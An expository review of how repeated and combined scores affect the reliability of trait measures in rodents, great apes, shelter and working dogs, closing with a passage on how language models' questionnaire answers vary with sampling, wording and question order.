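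Vidal's pairing of trials made the mice look more consistent over the long term than they were. Among males in the main group, walking in the enclosed arms correlated at .71 between trials 1 and 2 and at .56 between trials 3 and 4, but early trials correlated with late ones at only .22 on average. Vidal correlated the average of the odd trials with the average of the even trials and got .61, because each average contained one early and one late trial. Correlating the average of the first two trials with the average of the last two would have given about .27. The males' ranking apparently stayed fairly stable over a month or so and then changed. Fifteen mice are too few to be sure, but the example shows that odd–even correlations, which Epstein also used, can hide a slow drift.

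Vidal also averaged all four trials of each measure and compared the two tests. Males that walked a lot near the wall of the open field also walked a lot in the enclosed arms of the maze (*r* = .74), but among females the correlation was .05. With so few females, the true correlation could be anywhere from −.45 to .54. The averages gave good evidence that males have a general tendency to be active, but left the question open for females.

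The two rat studies disagree, and Vidal's results in mice are closer to Ossenkopp and Mazmanian's. Over four trials, droppings correlated with walking near the wall at −.78 in males and −.50 in females.

### Three tests, each repeated three times

Varga, Pejtsik and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough comparison of single and combined scores in *Repeated behavioral testing and the use of summary measures reveal trait anxiety*. They started from the common complaint that a single trial mostly captures a passing state. They tested rats and mice in the plus-maze, the open field and the light-dark box three times each over three weeks, in varying orders, then repeated the tests under harsher lighting in a fourth week. The main groups were 54 male rats, 27 female rats and 40 male mice. Not all of the female rats took the same set of tests as the male rats.

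They built three kinds of score:

- A single measure came from an animal's first exposure to one test. For rats it was the time spent in the part of the apparatus that rodents tend to avoid, such as the open arms of the maze, and for mice the number of entries into that part.
- A summary score averaged the repeats of one test. For rats it combined time and entries, and for mice it used entries alone.
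- A composite averaged the scores from different tests.

Time and number of entries are measured in different units, so Varga and colleagues first rescaled each measure from 0 for the lowest value in the group to 1 for the highest. They then reversed the sign so that a higher score meant more anxiety. If rats spent between 0 and 120 seconds in the open arms, a rat that spent 30 seconds there would score −.25. A rat that never entered them would score 0, the highest possible anxiety score.

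Single measures from different tests correlated weakly and inconsistently, as in the studies of boldness described earlier. As scores combined more repeats and more measures, they correlated more strongly in both rats and mice, and better predicted how the animals behaved in the fourth week. The composites did best, with a correlation of up to .78 between an animal's score under ordinary conditions and its score under harsher ones.

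The animals took the same three tests in both conditions, so the .78 mainly reflects how stable their behaviour in those tests was. Brighter light hardly made the light-dark test harsher for the rats, which behaved much as before. The score being predicted was also a composite, so part of the gain came from measuring the outcome better, as it did when Zentner and colleagues combined two assessments of the same children. Varga and colleagues found that one trial of the plus-maze or the light-dark box predicted behaviour under harsher conditions about 80 per cent as well as their best predictor did.

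A separate experiment with 28 male rats provides better evidence of a trait that carries over to other situations. After the usual three weeks of tests, the researchers taught these rats to associate one place with an unpleasant event, then measured how much they froze in a different, safe place. The composites predicted this freezing noticeably better than single anxiety measures, which predicted it poorly. None of the scores predicted how strongly the rats startled at a loud noise. In the main experiment, anxiety scores were also unrelated to levels of the stress hormone corticosterone, both at rest and straight after a test. The combined scores therefore reflected something broader than behaviour in one apparatus, but narrower than a general tendency to react strongly to anything alarming.

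The comparison between single and summary scores was not entirely fair in rats, because a summary score contained a second measure as well as two more trials. The improvement therefore can't be credited to repetition alone. The comparison was cleaner in mice, where both kinds of score used only entries. Varga and colleagues also chose which measures to combine partly by checking which ones correlated between tests in their own data. This would have made the correlations between tests somewhat higher than they would be in new animals, though it affected the predictions of later behaviour less.

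### When one trial did as well as several

Varga and colleagues also tested whether their scores could detect the effects of early isolation. They raised 30 male rats from weaning to adulthood, some in groups of four and some alone, and tested them in the plus-maze and the light-dark box. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more anxious the isolated rats appeared than the group-housed rats.

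| Score | Plus-maze | Light-dark box |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Average of first two trials | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Average of first three trials | 0.50 | 0.97 |

The effect of isolation was not significant in any single plus-maze trial after correction for multiple comparisons, but it was significant in the average of the first two. A researcher who had run the maze only once would have concluded that isolation had no clear effect. Averaging raised the estimated effect modestly, from 0.49 to 0.64, which was enough to make it significant in so small a study. Adding the third trial lowered the estimate again, because the two groups hardly differed that day (0.05).

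A single light-dark trial showed a larger effect than any average of plus-maze trials, and repeating the light-dark test added nothing. In this experiment, the choice of test mattered more than the number of trials. But the experiment compared groups, so it doesn't show that one light-dark trial is enough to judge an individual rat.

The light-dark box was also the most repeatable of the three tests, which helps explain why extra trials added little. Varga and colleagues still recommend three light-dark trials, a day apart, for the most precise results. They suggest adding the plus-maze for a fuller picture of an animal's anxiety.

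The results on gene activity are harder to interpret. Varga and colleagues measured gene activity in the prefrontal cortex of 27 of their male rats and looked for genes whose activity rose or fell with the anxiety scores. They found about three times as many such genes with summary scores as with single measures for the light-dark box, and eight times as many for the plus-maze. For the open field, they found none with either kind of score.

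The composite was linked to two genes, both already linked to the light-dark summary. If all three tests reflected one trait, the composite should have measured it best and been linked to the most genes. Varga and colleagues suggest that the tests capture distinct forms of anxiety, since most genes linked to one test were not linked to another. If so, averaging repeats of one test made the score more reliable partly by measuring more precisely what was specific to that test, which the composite then diluted.

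A longer list of genes also doesn't prove that a score is better, because some of the genes may be false positives. Varga and colleagues used a second method of measuring gene activity to recheck 45 genes, nearly all chosen because their links with anxiety looked most stable. The two methods agreed significantly for only 8 of them. The researchers argue that most of the other differences were too small for the second method to detect. If so, those findings are unconfirmed but not refuted.

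A study of two mouse strains shows how averaging a weak test with a strong one can dilute the strong one's result. Harrison, Creeth and colleagues (2020), in *Unified Behavioral Scoring for Preclinical Models*, compared 40 C57BL/6J mice with 33 mice of the 129 strain. They measured anxiety with a circular version of the plus-maze, a light-dark box and the rise in stress hormones in the mice's droppings after a night exposed to the smell of a fox. They rescaled every measure, averaged the measures within each test and then averaged the tests, so that each test counted equally, however many measures it had.

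Mice of the 129 strain were significantly more anxious on the combined score, by roughly 0.6 standard deviations. The difference was about 1.5 standard deviations on time spent in the light compartment alone. The strains did not differ significantly on any measure from the circular maze, on the rise in hormones, or on the number of entries into the light. Averaging these measures with the one that clearly separated the strains made the difference look smaller.

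A researcher could not have known beforehand which of the seven anxiety measures would work best, and choosing it afterwards makes false findings more likely. Even if the strains had not differed and the measures had been unrelated, there would have been about a 30 per cent chance that at least one measure would reach the usual threshold of significance by luck. A combined score avoids this problem because it requires only one statistical test, which Harrison and colleagues present as a main advantage.

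The combined score depends on which measures go into it. Harrison and colleagues counted both the time a young mouse spent sniffing an unfamiliar adult and the time it spent being attacked by that adult as signs of sociability. They checked that such measures fitted together statistically, but a reader may doubt that both reflect the same trait. Each mouse also took each test only once, so the study shows a difference between strains but not whether the same individual mice would stand out a month later.

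### Whether repeated testing spoils the test

Many researchers give the plus-maze only once because the animal learns about it. Pharmacologists also avoid repeating it because benzodiazepine tranquillisers make a rodent more willing to enter the open arms on its first trial, but this effect fades once the animal has been in the maze. Researchers call this one-trial tolerance, and many take it to mean that the second trial no longer measures anxiety.

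Varga and colleagues answer that a test can become less sensitive to one class of drug and still rank animals by how anxious they are. Their isolation experiment gives this some support, since the groups differed about as much on the second plus-maze trial (0.44) as on the first. The difference was near zero on the third trial, which suggests that only a few trials may be useful. The problem also depends on the test. On average, the time rats and mice spent in the more exposed part changed over the three trials in the plus-maze and the open field, but not in the light-dark box.

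Schrader, Taylor and colleagues (2018), in *Repeated elevated plus maze trials as a measure for tracking within-subjects behavioral performance*, gave eight rats 13 plus-maze trials of 15 minutes, two a week. The rats' total movement stayed fairly stable. Their time in the open arms rose unevenly, along a trend from about 90 seconds to about 240, but on average they never came to prefer the open arms. Schrader and colleagues conclude that repeated testing is valid if the study includes untreated animals to show how much of any change is due to repetition alone.

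With only eight rats, it is hard to tell whether they all changed equally and so kept their ranking. When researchers repeat a test, they should give every animal the same number of trials. Otherwise an animal on its third trial may look bolder than one on its first.

### Great apes in sixteen situations

Laboratory rodents usually take a few similar tests, most of which expose the animal in an unfamiliar enclosure. Uher, Asendorpf and Call (2008), in *Personality in the behaviour of great apes*, sampled behaviour far more widely in five bonobos, five chimpanzees, five gorillas and five orang-utans at Leipzig Zoo. They observed all 20 apes in two group situations and also gave 16 of them 14 different tests. In one test, a person in a rubber mask and a dark wig offered grapes through the mesh. In another, a recording of a French news programme suddenly started playing. In a third, the ape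 received a box with 20 buttons that had previously released food but no longer did.

Uher and colleagues recorded 76 behaviours in apes as signs of 19 traits, such as anxiousness, curiosity and aggressiveness towards humans. They repeated most tests several times within about two weeks, then ran the whole programme again after a break of about two weeks. Averages of the same behaviour in the two periods correlated at .78, much as human averages do. Combined scores for friendliness to youngsters correlated at .97, but those for impulsiveness correlated at only .29, possibly because the apes learned that a blocked food box would not open.

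However, measures of the same trait in different situations correlated at only .19 on average, while the apes' scores within each situation correlated at .69 between the two periods. For example, some apes were more aggressive than others towards a familiar keeper but not towards the masked stranger, and others showed the reverse. These patterns tended to recur in the second period, as similar patterns had among the children at the summer camp.

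The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how much reliability is gained by combining different situations. Aggressiveness correlated at .25 between any two of four situations, so a total over all four would have a reliability of about .57 as a measure of aggressiveness across such situations. Friendliness to humans correlated at .64 between three situations, which gives a reliability of about .84. An assessor could therefore describe one of these apes as friendly to people with some confidence after three tests, but would need many more to call one aggressive with the same confidence.

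Averaging several behaviors also can't show whether they are signs of the same trait. While an experimenter slowly cut up fruit in front of them, the apes showed excitement by pacing, rocking, scratching, grinning, calling, shaking a wrist or changing position. These seven signs were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.06, but each ape's pattern of signs was fairly stable. Uher and colleagues interpret this as apes expressing the same arousal in different ways. If so, a researcher who recorded only scratching would mistake an excited ape that paces for a calm one. But the figures would be the same if scratching and pacing were simply separate habits.

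These numbers are all rough because they come from so few animals. Pooling four species may also make individuals look more consistent than they are, since any lasting difference between gorillas and chimpanzees counts as a lasting difference between individuals. Uher and colleagues saw no clear sign of species differences, but they had too few apes of each species to test for them properly.

In a companion paper, *Personality assessment in the Great Apes*, Uher and Asendorpf (2008) compared behavioural measures from the same 20 apes with two kinds of human ratings. They note that ratings and observed behaviour both tend to be stable over time in primates, as in people.

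A combined score can be stable over time even when the tests in it combine poorly. Uher and colleagues measured persistence by how long an ape kept pressing the unrewarded buttons and by how often it was busy with the puzzle-like feeding boxes in its enclosure. Combined persistence scores correlated at .78 between the two periods, but the two measures correlated at −.30. Apes that pressed the buttons longer tended to be busy with the boxes less often.

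## Whether dog temperament tests predict behaviour in the home and at work

Animal shelters test dogs to decide which to offer for adoption, and guide-dog, police and detection-dog programmes test puppies to decide which are worth training. The dogs then go on to homes or jobs, so researchers can compare their test scores with behaviour that matters in practice, which they can rarely do with laboratory rats.

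### Many subtests in one session

*Results of Behavioral Evaluations Predict Length of Stay for Shelter Dogs* (McGuire, Chan and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical evaluation at a shelter in New York State. About three days after a dog arrived, an evaluator gave it nine tests, several with more than one part. She stared at the dog in its cage, stroked it, lifted its lip to look at its teeth, hugged it, and tried to pull away its food bowl with an artificial hand. Then the dog met a stranger, and finally another dog.

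The dog takes all these tests in one session, in strange surroundings, days after losing its home, so fear of the place can affect every result. The results also depend on when the dog is tested. Clay, Paterson and colleagues (2020), in *Do Behaviour Assessments in a Shelter Predict the Behaviour of Dogs Post-Adoption?*, cite research in which shelter dogs showed more aggression two weeks after admission than after a day or two.

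Shelters also differ in how they combine the results. Patronek and Bradley (2016), in *No better than flipping a coin*, report that the threshold for calling a dog aggressive ranges from a single growl in any subtest to several bites on a fake hand or a doll. A shelter that fails a dog for one growl is judging it by its worst response rather than an average, so each extra subtest gives the dog another chance to fail.

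Sensitivity is the share of dogs with a problem that fail the evaluation, and specificity is the share of dogs without one that pass. Patronek and Bradley point out that failing a dog for any single failed subtest raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, while requiring several failed subtests does the reverse.

Suppose an evaluation has ten subtests, and in each one a harmless dog has a 5 per cent chance of growling and a dog that would cause trouble at home has a 30 per cent chance. If growls in different subtests are independent, failing every dog that growls at least once gives a sensitivity of 97 per cent but a specificity of only 60 per cent, so two in five harmless dogs fail. Failing only dogs that growl in at least two subtests lowers sensitivity to 85 per cent but raises specificity to 91 per cent. The improvement would be smaller in a real shelter, because a frightened but harmless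 dog may growl in several subtests.

### How likely a failed dog is to be a problem

Once a dog has failed, the shelter needs to know how likely it is to cause trouble in a home. This likelihood is the test's positive predictive value. It depends on prevalence, the share of all tested dogs that have the problem, as well as on sensitivity and specificity:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

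If few dogs have the problem, even a small error rate among the many harmless ones produces more false alarms than correct detections.

Patronek and Bradley put plausible numbers into this formula. They had no trustworthy accuracy figures for shelter evaluations, partly because shelters rarely place the dogs that fail. So they borrowed figures from a meta-analysis of tools that predict whether people will commit violent crimes (sensitivity 92 per cent, specificity 36 per cent) or any crime (41 and 80 per cent). They also tried 85 per cent for both sensitivity and specificity, which they considered wildly optimistic.

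To estimate the prevalence of aggression, they started with telephone surveys suggesting that dogs bit roughly 4.5 million Americans a year. If each bite came from a different dog, about 9 per cent of dogs bit someone in a given year, and about 1.3 per cent bit someone who then sought medical attention. To include growling and snapping, they used 16 per cent, the share of rehomed dogs whose owners gave aggression as the reason for rehoming them. Three other sources gave figures between 11 and 15 per cent.

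| Sensitivity / specificity | Problem behaviour | Prevalence | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% / 36% | Bite needing medical attention | 1.3% | 2% |
| 92% / 36% | Any bite in a year | 9% | 12% |
| 41% / 80% | Any bite in a year | 9% | 17% |
| 92% / 36% | Biting or warning behaviour | 16% | 22% |
| 41% / 80% | Biting or warning behaviour | 16% | 28% |
| 85% / 85% | Biting or warning behaviour | 16% | 52% |

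In the last row, about 27 of every 100 dogs fail, and 13 of those would have been fine. Patronek and Bradley conclude that a failed evaluation is little more informative to a shelter than a coin toss, and often less.

In the best case, the test does better than a coin toss. If a shelter failed dogs by tossing a coin, 16 per cent of the failed dogs would be troublesome, the same share as in the whole group. With the test, the share is 52 per cent, more than three times as high. That might justify a closer look or a stay in a foster home, but a shelter that euthanized every failed dog would kill almost as many harmless dogs as troublesome ones. If the test were only as accurate as the violence-prediction tools, it would be little better than a coin toss, because 69 of every 100 dogs would fail and only 22 per cent of those would be troublesome.

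Patronek and Bradley also report figures from a study of real dogs, in which Planta and De Meester gave 330 privately owned dogs 16 subtests outdoors and collected information on their behaviour at home over at least a year. With a slightly lenient cut-off, sensitivity was 67 per cent and specificity 95 per cent, and 83 per cent of the dogs that failed were aggressive at home. More than a quarter of the dogs had already bitten someone, which raised that last figure. If only 16 per cent of dogs were aggressive, the same sensitivity and specificity would still give about 72 per cent, well above the figure in the supposedly optimistic scenario. But a test that separates known biters from ordinary pets may do worse in a shelter, where staff have usually removed the obviously dangerous dogs before testing.

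A test's predictive value also depends on what counts as a problem. In a survey of 3,226 dogs at veterinary clinics, owners reported that 41 per cent had growled or snarled at someone familiar. If a shelter counted any such growl as a problem, a test with 85 per cent sensitivity and specificity would have a predictive value of about 80 per cent. The value would be that high because the behaviour is common among family pets, even though the test would be no more accurate.

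Changing the scoring rule has a similar effect in the hypothetical evaluation with ten subtests. At a prevalence of 16 per cent, 32 per cent of the dogs that fail for a single growl would have real behaviour problems, compared with 65 per cent of those that growl in two or more subtests. A shelter can start requiring growls in two subtests before it fails a dog without running any new tests.

### Testing a failed dog again

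In the invented shelter described at the start, 8 of the 10 biters and 18 of the 90 harmless dogs failed the evaluation. Its sensitivity and specificity were therefore both 80 per cent, and a dog that failed had a 31 per cent chance of being a biter.

If the shelter gives those 26 dogs a second, equally accurate test, and the errors on the two tests are independent, on average 6.4 of the biters and 3.6 of the harmless dogs will fail again. A dog that fails twice therefore has a 64 per cent chance of being a biter. A dog that fails once and then passes has a 10 per cent chance, the same as an untested dog. However, if the shelter required two failures, it would miss 36 per cent of the biters, up from 20 per cent with one test.

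The errors of two tests in the same shelter are not independent. A harmless dog that failed the first because kennels terrify it will probably fail the second for the same reason. If harmless dogs that failed once have a 60 per cent chance of failing again, and biters a 90 per cent chance, a dog that fails twice has only a 40 per cent chance of being a biter. The shelter would learn more from someone who has seen the dog elsewhere, such as its former owner or a foster carer.

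A former owner's report can also fail to predict how a dog will behave in a new home. *Abilities of Canine Shelter Behavioral Evaluations and Owner Surrender Profiles* compares shelter tests and former owners' reports with what adopters said about "resource guarding", in which a dog threatens people who approach its food or possessions. At least half of the dogs that guarded in the shelter did not guard in their new homes, and the same was true of more than half of the dogs whose former owners had reported guarding. Those owners had seen their dogs on many occasions, but only in one household, and the habit often did not carry over to another.

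Former owners were more accurate when they reported no guarding, as almost 94 per cent of those dogs did not guard after adoption. But that figure would be high anyway if few dogs guard, and in Clay and colleagues' survey of adopters, more than 90 per cent had no concern about their dog's behaviour around its food.

### Following dogs into their new homes

In 2019 Patronek, Bradley and Elizabeth Arps reviewed 17 published studies of dog evaluations that shelters used or might use. According to the National Canine Research Council's summary, only five reported how well observers agreed, and three of those found acceptable agreement. Six tested whether dogs behaved the same way when retested, and two of those found any consistency. None checked whether a dog would get the same result in another shelter. Six looked for correlations between test results and behaviour at another time, such as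 in the home, and the reviewers judged all the findings too weak or too flawed to establish a link.

The reviewers also calculated the share of dogs failing a test that were wrongly labelled. In the studies themselves, mostly of owned dogs, it ranged from 11.8 to 53.7 per cent, with an average of 35.1. For ordinary shelter populations, where fewer dogs have the problem being tested for, they estimated a range of 28.8 to 84 per cent, with an average of 63.8.

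Of the three reviewers, Patronek is a paid consultant to the National Canine Research Council, and Bradley and Arps are its employees. These ties matter less for the predictive values, which readers can check, than for the reviewers' judgements about which correlations are strong enough or which samples are too biased to count.

Despite their criticism of the evaluations, they called for a moratorium only on using them as "the sole determinant of a dog's fate", according to AVMA's *In Short* (2019), a news column for American veterinarians. They wanted shelters to rely on the dog's history and everyday behaviour instead.

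Clay and colleagues defend shelter evaluations as one source of information among several. They followed 123 dogs that had each taken 11 tests in a 15-minute session at an Australian shelter, and interviewed adopters by telephone a month after adoption. Friendliness, fear and anxiety in the shelter predicted some related behaviour in the home. For example, dogs that were friendly towards a toddler-sized doll had about 15 times the odds of being playful with children, but the plausible range for that figure ran from 1.4 to 154. Several other links barely reached statistical significance, and 13 of the behaviours adopters reported were unrelated to the evaluation.

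The evaluation did not reliably predict aggression, food guarding or distress when left alone. The study could barely test whether it predicts aggression, because the shelter did not rehome dogs that showed it. Only one of the 123 dogs had been aggressive towards the stranger in the test. Clay and colleagues acknowledge that they could not properly assess whether the evaluation detects such problems, and they recommend combining it with the dog's history, veterinary examinations and continued observation in the kennel.

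Other follow-up studies have the same problem. Christensen and colleagues followed dogs that had passed an evaluation and found that 40.9 per cent lunged, growled, snapped or bit within 13 months of adoption. Patronek and Bradley note that this is close to the share of ordinary pets that growl. The shelter had euthanized the dogs that failed, so nobody could tell whether they would have behaved any worse.

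McGuire and colleagues measured a different outcome, how long 975 dogs waited for adoption. Depending on the test, between 0 and 4.1 per cent of the dogs behaved dangerously. Dogs that behaved dangerously on meeting another dog waited longer, as did some that guarded food, probably because fewer people could take them. This helps a shelter plan its space, but it does not show how the dogs behaved after they left. Studies disagree on whether adopters return food guarders more often than other dogs. In one, adopters returned severe food guarders more often. In another, they returned 5 per cent of food guarders and 9 per cent of other dogs, but the shelter had given the food guarders' adopters a feeding plan.

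Using many subtests does not guarantee that a dog's shelter scores will match its scores after rehoming. *An Evaluation of a Behaviour Assessment* (Poulsen, Lisle and Phillips, 2010) studied a scheme that summed 28 tests, each scored from 0 to 5. Of 236 dogs, 130 passed, 82 failed and 24 fell in between. A different assessor repeated the tests on 39 dogs about 80 days after rehoming, and the shelter scores correlated with the repeat scores only for tests that involved no direct contact with the assessor. Summing reduces the effect of chance errors in individual tests, but it does not remove the effect of the shelter or of a single assessor on all 28.

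Goold and Newberry (2017), in *Modelling personality, plasticity and predictability in shelter dogs*, analysed 19,281 records of how 3,263 dogs reacted to unfamiliar people during their first month in a shelter, about six records per dog. Their predictions were most accurate when the model allowed dogs to differ in their average behaviour, in how they changed over the month, and in how erratic they were. Repeated records let staff distinguish a dog that is settling down from one that is not. But all the records come from the shelter, so they cannot show whether the pattern continues in a home.

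*Development and Validation of an Observational Behavior Tool (LIFE™)* (2026) similarly summarizes earlier research as showing that temperament tests have some ability to predict fear and anxiety after adoption, but little ability to predict aggression.

### Consistency over months and years

*Personality Consistency in Dogs* (Fratkin, Sinn and colleagues, 2013) combined 822 estimates from 31 studies that had assessed the same dogs at least twice, on average 21 weeks apart. The overall correlation between assessments was .43, close to the average of .37 that Bell and colleagues found for undomesticated animals.

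Dogs first tested as adults were more consistent (.51) than those first tested as puppies (.30). Among adults, the correlation was .60 when the two tests were less than 10 weeks apart and .32 when they were more than 24 weeks apart. It was .49 when researchers used the same test both times and .27 when they used different ones. A shelter evaluation followed by a questionnaire in the new home counts as using different tests. Fratkin and colleagues caution that different tests often took place in different settings, so the figures do not separate the effect of changing the test from the effect of moving the dog.

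They expected averages of several behaviours to be more consistent than single behaviours, but found no significant difference. Their table lists consistencies of .45 for single measures and .40 for averages (the text reverses the two figures). If the averages had combined even two equivalent measures with independent errors, their expected consistency would be about .62 by the Spearman–Brown formula.

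Fratkin and colleagues' failure to find a gain from averaging does not refute the formula, because they were comparing different studies. The studies that used averages may also have tested younger dogs or waited longer between tests. Many of the averaged behaviours may have come from a single session and shared its errors. Fratkin and colleagues suggest that some researchers combined behaviours that did not belong together, but they could not check this because studies of dogs often do not report how well the items in a score agree. They also cite a study of military dogs in which combined measures predicted certification better than single ones.

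A carefully built battery can do much better than .43. *Personality traits in companion dogs* describes a battery that scores pet dogs on five traits, and reports that adults' scores were very consistent over several years. However, these dogs were retested on the same battery and had not just lost their homes.

### Puppy tests

Riemer, Müller and colleagues followed Border collies from birth to adulthood in *The Predictive Value of Early Behavioural Assessments in Pet Dogs* (2014). They tested 99 puppies at 2 to 10 days old, recording how much each one moved and cried when alone and how hard it sucked on a finger. They tested 134 puppies at six to seven weeks in a 20-minute, 11-part session, and tested 50 of the dogs again at one and a half to two years.

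After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found that the newborns' behaviour did not predict anything measured later. The researchers had expected ten links between the puppy and adult tests but found only one. Puppies that explored an unfamiliar room more actively also tended to do so as adults, with a correlation of about .39.

Only about 45 dogs had taken both the puppy and the adult test. If each true correlation had been .30, the average for puppies in Fratkin and colleagues' analysis, the study would have had roughly an even chance of detecting any one of them, so it could have missed several real links. But how a puppy greeted a stranger was almost unrelated to how it did so as an adult, and more playful puppies tended to be slightly less playful as adults. Riemer and colleagues had also used different tests at the two ages, so they could not tell whether the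 dogs had changed or the tests had measured different things. They add that links too weak to detect in their sample would be of little use for judging an individual puppy.

Larger studies have also been discouraging. Wilsson and Sundgren's study of 630 German shepherds, cited by Riemer and colleagues, found that puppy tests corresponded poorly with the dogs' adult behaviour and their performance in service. Asher and colleagues tested 465 puppies before they trained as guide dogs. Of the 450 that scored above the cut-off, 66 per cent qualified, compared with 64 per cent of the whole group. The score was much more informative about the 15 below the cut-off, 14 of which failed to qualify.

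A shelter test that fails many dogs produces mostly false alarms. Asher and colleagues' test of guide-dog puppies gave very few dogs a low score, and failing to qualify was common, so nearly all the low-scoring dogs did not qualify. But the test identified only 14 of the roughly 167 dogs that did not qualify. A guide-dog programme could use such a test to avoid the expense of training a few unsuitable puppies, but not to pick the best ones.

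Goddard and Beilharz found that single tests at 4 to 10 weeks predicted adult behaviour poorly. A summary score combining tests between 8 weeks and 3 months gave some indication of how fearful a dog would be, but they still advised waiting until 6 months before using fearfulness to choose dogs for breeding.

### Working-dog programmes

Programmes that raise their own dogs can test them repeatedly under similar conditions. In *Validation of a Behavior Test for Predicting Puppies' Suitability as Detection Dogs* (2021), Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues tested 60 puppies at Auburn University in Alabama at about 3, 6 and 12 months of age and again at the end of training. At each age the dogs encountered startling objects and noises and walked through busy places. They also searched for hidden toys or scents, except at 12 months, when they were just moving from toys to scents. Customers or the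 university's breeding programme eventually selected 28 of the 60 dogs.

Puppies that stayed calmer around startling things at 3 months were more likely to be selected, and the link was stronger at around 12 months. Combined scores for interest in the toy did not predict selection at any age, and neither did combined scores for searching at the ages when the dogs searched. This may be because generations of breeding had left the dogs too similar in these respects. With so many scores and only 60 dogs, some of the weaker findings may be due to chance.

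Lazarowski and colleagues also cite a study of an earlier American breeding programme, in which McGarrity and colleagues found that ratings at any single age did not predict which dogs the programme would select for training, but improvement over the first year did. Averaging the ratings across ages would have hidden that improvement.

Zheng, Lazarowski and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral components define operational suitability metric for detection dog success*, compared scores on separate subtests with a trainer's overall judgement. Trainers at Auburn assessed 304 dogs at 3, 6, 10 and 12 months, giving each dog subtest scores and a single score for overall suitability. The overall score at 12 months predicted with 74.3 per cent accuracy whether a dog would succeed. Since 62.5 per cent of the dogs succeeded, using the overall score produced about a third fewer errors than predicting success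 for every dog.

In this case it was useful to combine different subtests, which the trainers did in their heads. Zheng and colleagues could largely reproduce the trainers' judgement with a formula based on five subtest scores. The formula's results correlated with that judgement at more than .84 at every age. Of the dogs that the formula marked as suitable, 76.7 per cent succeeded. As in McGarrity's study, suitability scores rose over time in the successful dogs but not in the others.

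Trainers gave the 12-month score near the end of training, and they worked for the programme that decided which dogs to keep for breeding. The score may therefore partly reflect a decision already under way, although outside clients chose many of the successful dogs. Overall ratings also seem to predict outcomes only when dogs are older. In Lazarowski and colleagues' study, the evaluator's general rating did not predict outcomes at 3 months but did at each later age.

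The best kind of test also depends on which mistake a programme wants to avoid. *Genome scanning of behavioral selection in a canine olfactory detection breeding cohort* compares three studies of working dogs. Two focused on cognitive skills, one of them with a battery of 25 tests, and were better at predicting which dogs would succeed. The third used questionnaires about problem behaviour and was better at predicting which would fail. If a programme added both kinds of score together, a dog's high score for problem-solving could hide its fear of traffic.

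In *Temporal consistency of behavior trait measurements in guide dogs*, Hilby, Rendahl and colleagues (2025) analysed 15,374 evaluations of 3,969 Labradors from an American guide-dog school, which assessed each dog up to eight times between puppyhood and placement. For each group of related behaviours, they calculated both the average score and the lowest one, because a good average can hide one serious weakness.

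Like a shelter that fails a dog for one growl, the guide-dog school uses the lowest score, but it also checks whether the weakness recurs. It usually releases a dog only if it keeps reacting badly despite training. Evaluations agreed best when they were similar in kind and no more than three to six months apart. Dogs that scored well early usually continued to do so, while those that scored poorly either improved or left the programme. The later evaluations therefore came mostly from the better dogs, and Hilby and colleagues could not observe how the released dogs would have developed.

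## How much a language model's measured traits change with the prompt

Researchers can repeat a test on a language model far more often than on a dog. A model generates text using its weights, the billions of numbers that developers set by training it, and ordinary use does not change them. Each new conversation therefore starts afresh unless someone supplies a record of earlier ones. This avoids the habituation that limits repeated tests of animals, but even a thousand answers to one prompt can all share the same error.

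### Individuals, occasions and situations

| Animal test | Language model | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Individual: one rat | One fixed set of weights with one system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | A new system prompt can change behaviour greatly, so one set of weights can yield many individuals |
| Occasion: another day | A fresh sample: the same prompt in a new conversation | Nothing happens to the model between samples, so less varies than between a rat's Monday and Tuesday |
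| Situation: a different test | A different scenario | Rewording a scenario is a smaller change, more like repainting the arena |

A researcher has to decide whether the system prompt is part of the individual being measured. A company's tutoring assistant and its customer-service assistant may run on the same weights. If the claim is about the tutor, its system prompt is part of the individual. To make a claim about the weights, the researcher has to test them under several system prompts and count differences in the results between prompts as error.

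Trait claims also require comparing individuals within a population, and there are few language models. With 25 models, an observed correlation of .30 would be consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −.1 to .6.

Models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Repeated samples can still be very similar. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had six models play patients and answer a symptom questionnaire in 50 separate conversations. For five of the models, the standard deviation of the scores averaged 2 to 4 per cent of the mean. In 30 per cent of the combinations of question and condition, the model gave the same answer all 50 times.

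Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found similar agreement in free-form advice. They gave 25 models 2,262 scenarios in which a user had to choose between two actions, and sampled each model's reply 20 times. Even where people were evenly divided, a model recommended the same action in more than 91 per cent of its samples on average.

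Twenty responses to one scenario may add little to the first. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, points out that agreement between runs supports conclusions only about the prompt and model used. The same limit applies to repeated open-field trials.

### Changing the wording, the order or the earlier conversation

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) tested up to 29 models per experiment with two standard questionnaires totalling 71 items. One covers the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The models rated each statement from 1 to 5. In most experiments the researchers set the temperature to zero to minimize chance variation between samples.

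Larger models gave steadier answers across 250 question orders. But even for models with more than 400 billion weights, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 points.

That figure is for single questions, while a Big Five score averages the answers to about nine. If a new order shifted each answer independently, a standard deviation of 0.3 per question would shrink to about 0.1 for the trait score. If it shifted all nine answers by the same amount, the trait score would vary by the full 0.3.

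Whether 0.3 is large also depends on how much the models differ. One administration would have a reliability of .50 if the models' true trait scores also had a standard deviation of 0.3, and .80 if that standard deviation were 0.6. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the basis for consistent behaviour, but variation in single answers is not enough to establish that.

They also tried other changes:

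- **Rewording.** They wrote 100 versions of each question. In the four models with at least 50 billion weights, rewording produced more variation than reordering did. In the 19 smaller models, the difference was not significant.
- **Reasoning first.** Models usually varied more when they reasoned step by step before answering. Tosato and colleagues suggest that different justifications led to different ratings.
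- **Questions suited to models.** They replaced "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", and made similar changes to other items about human experience. Answers varied about as much as before, so the oddness of asking a model about its moods can't explain the variation.

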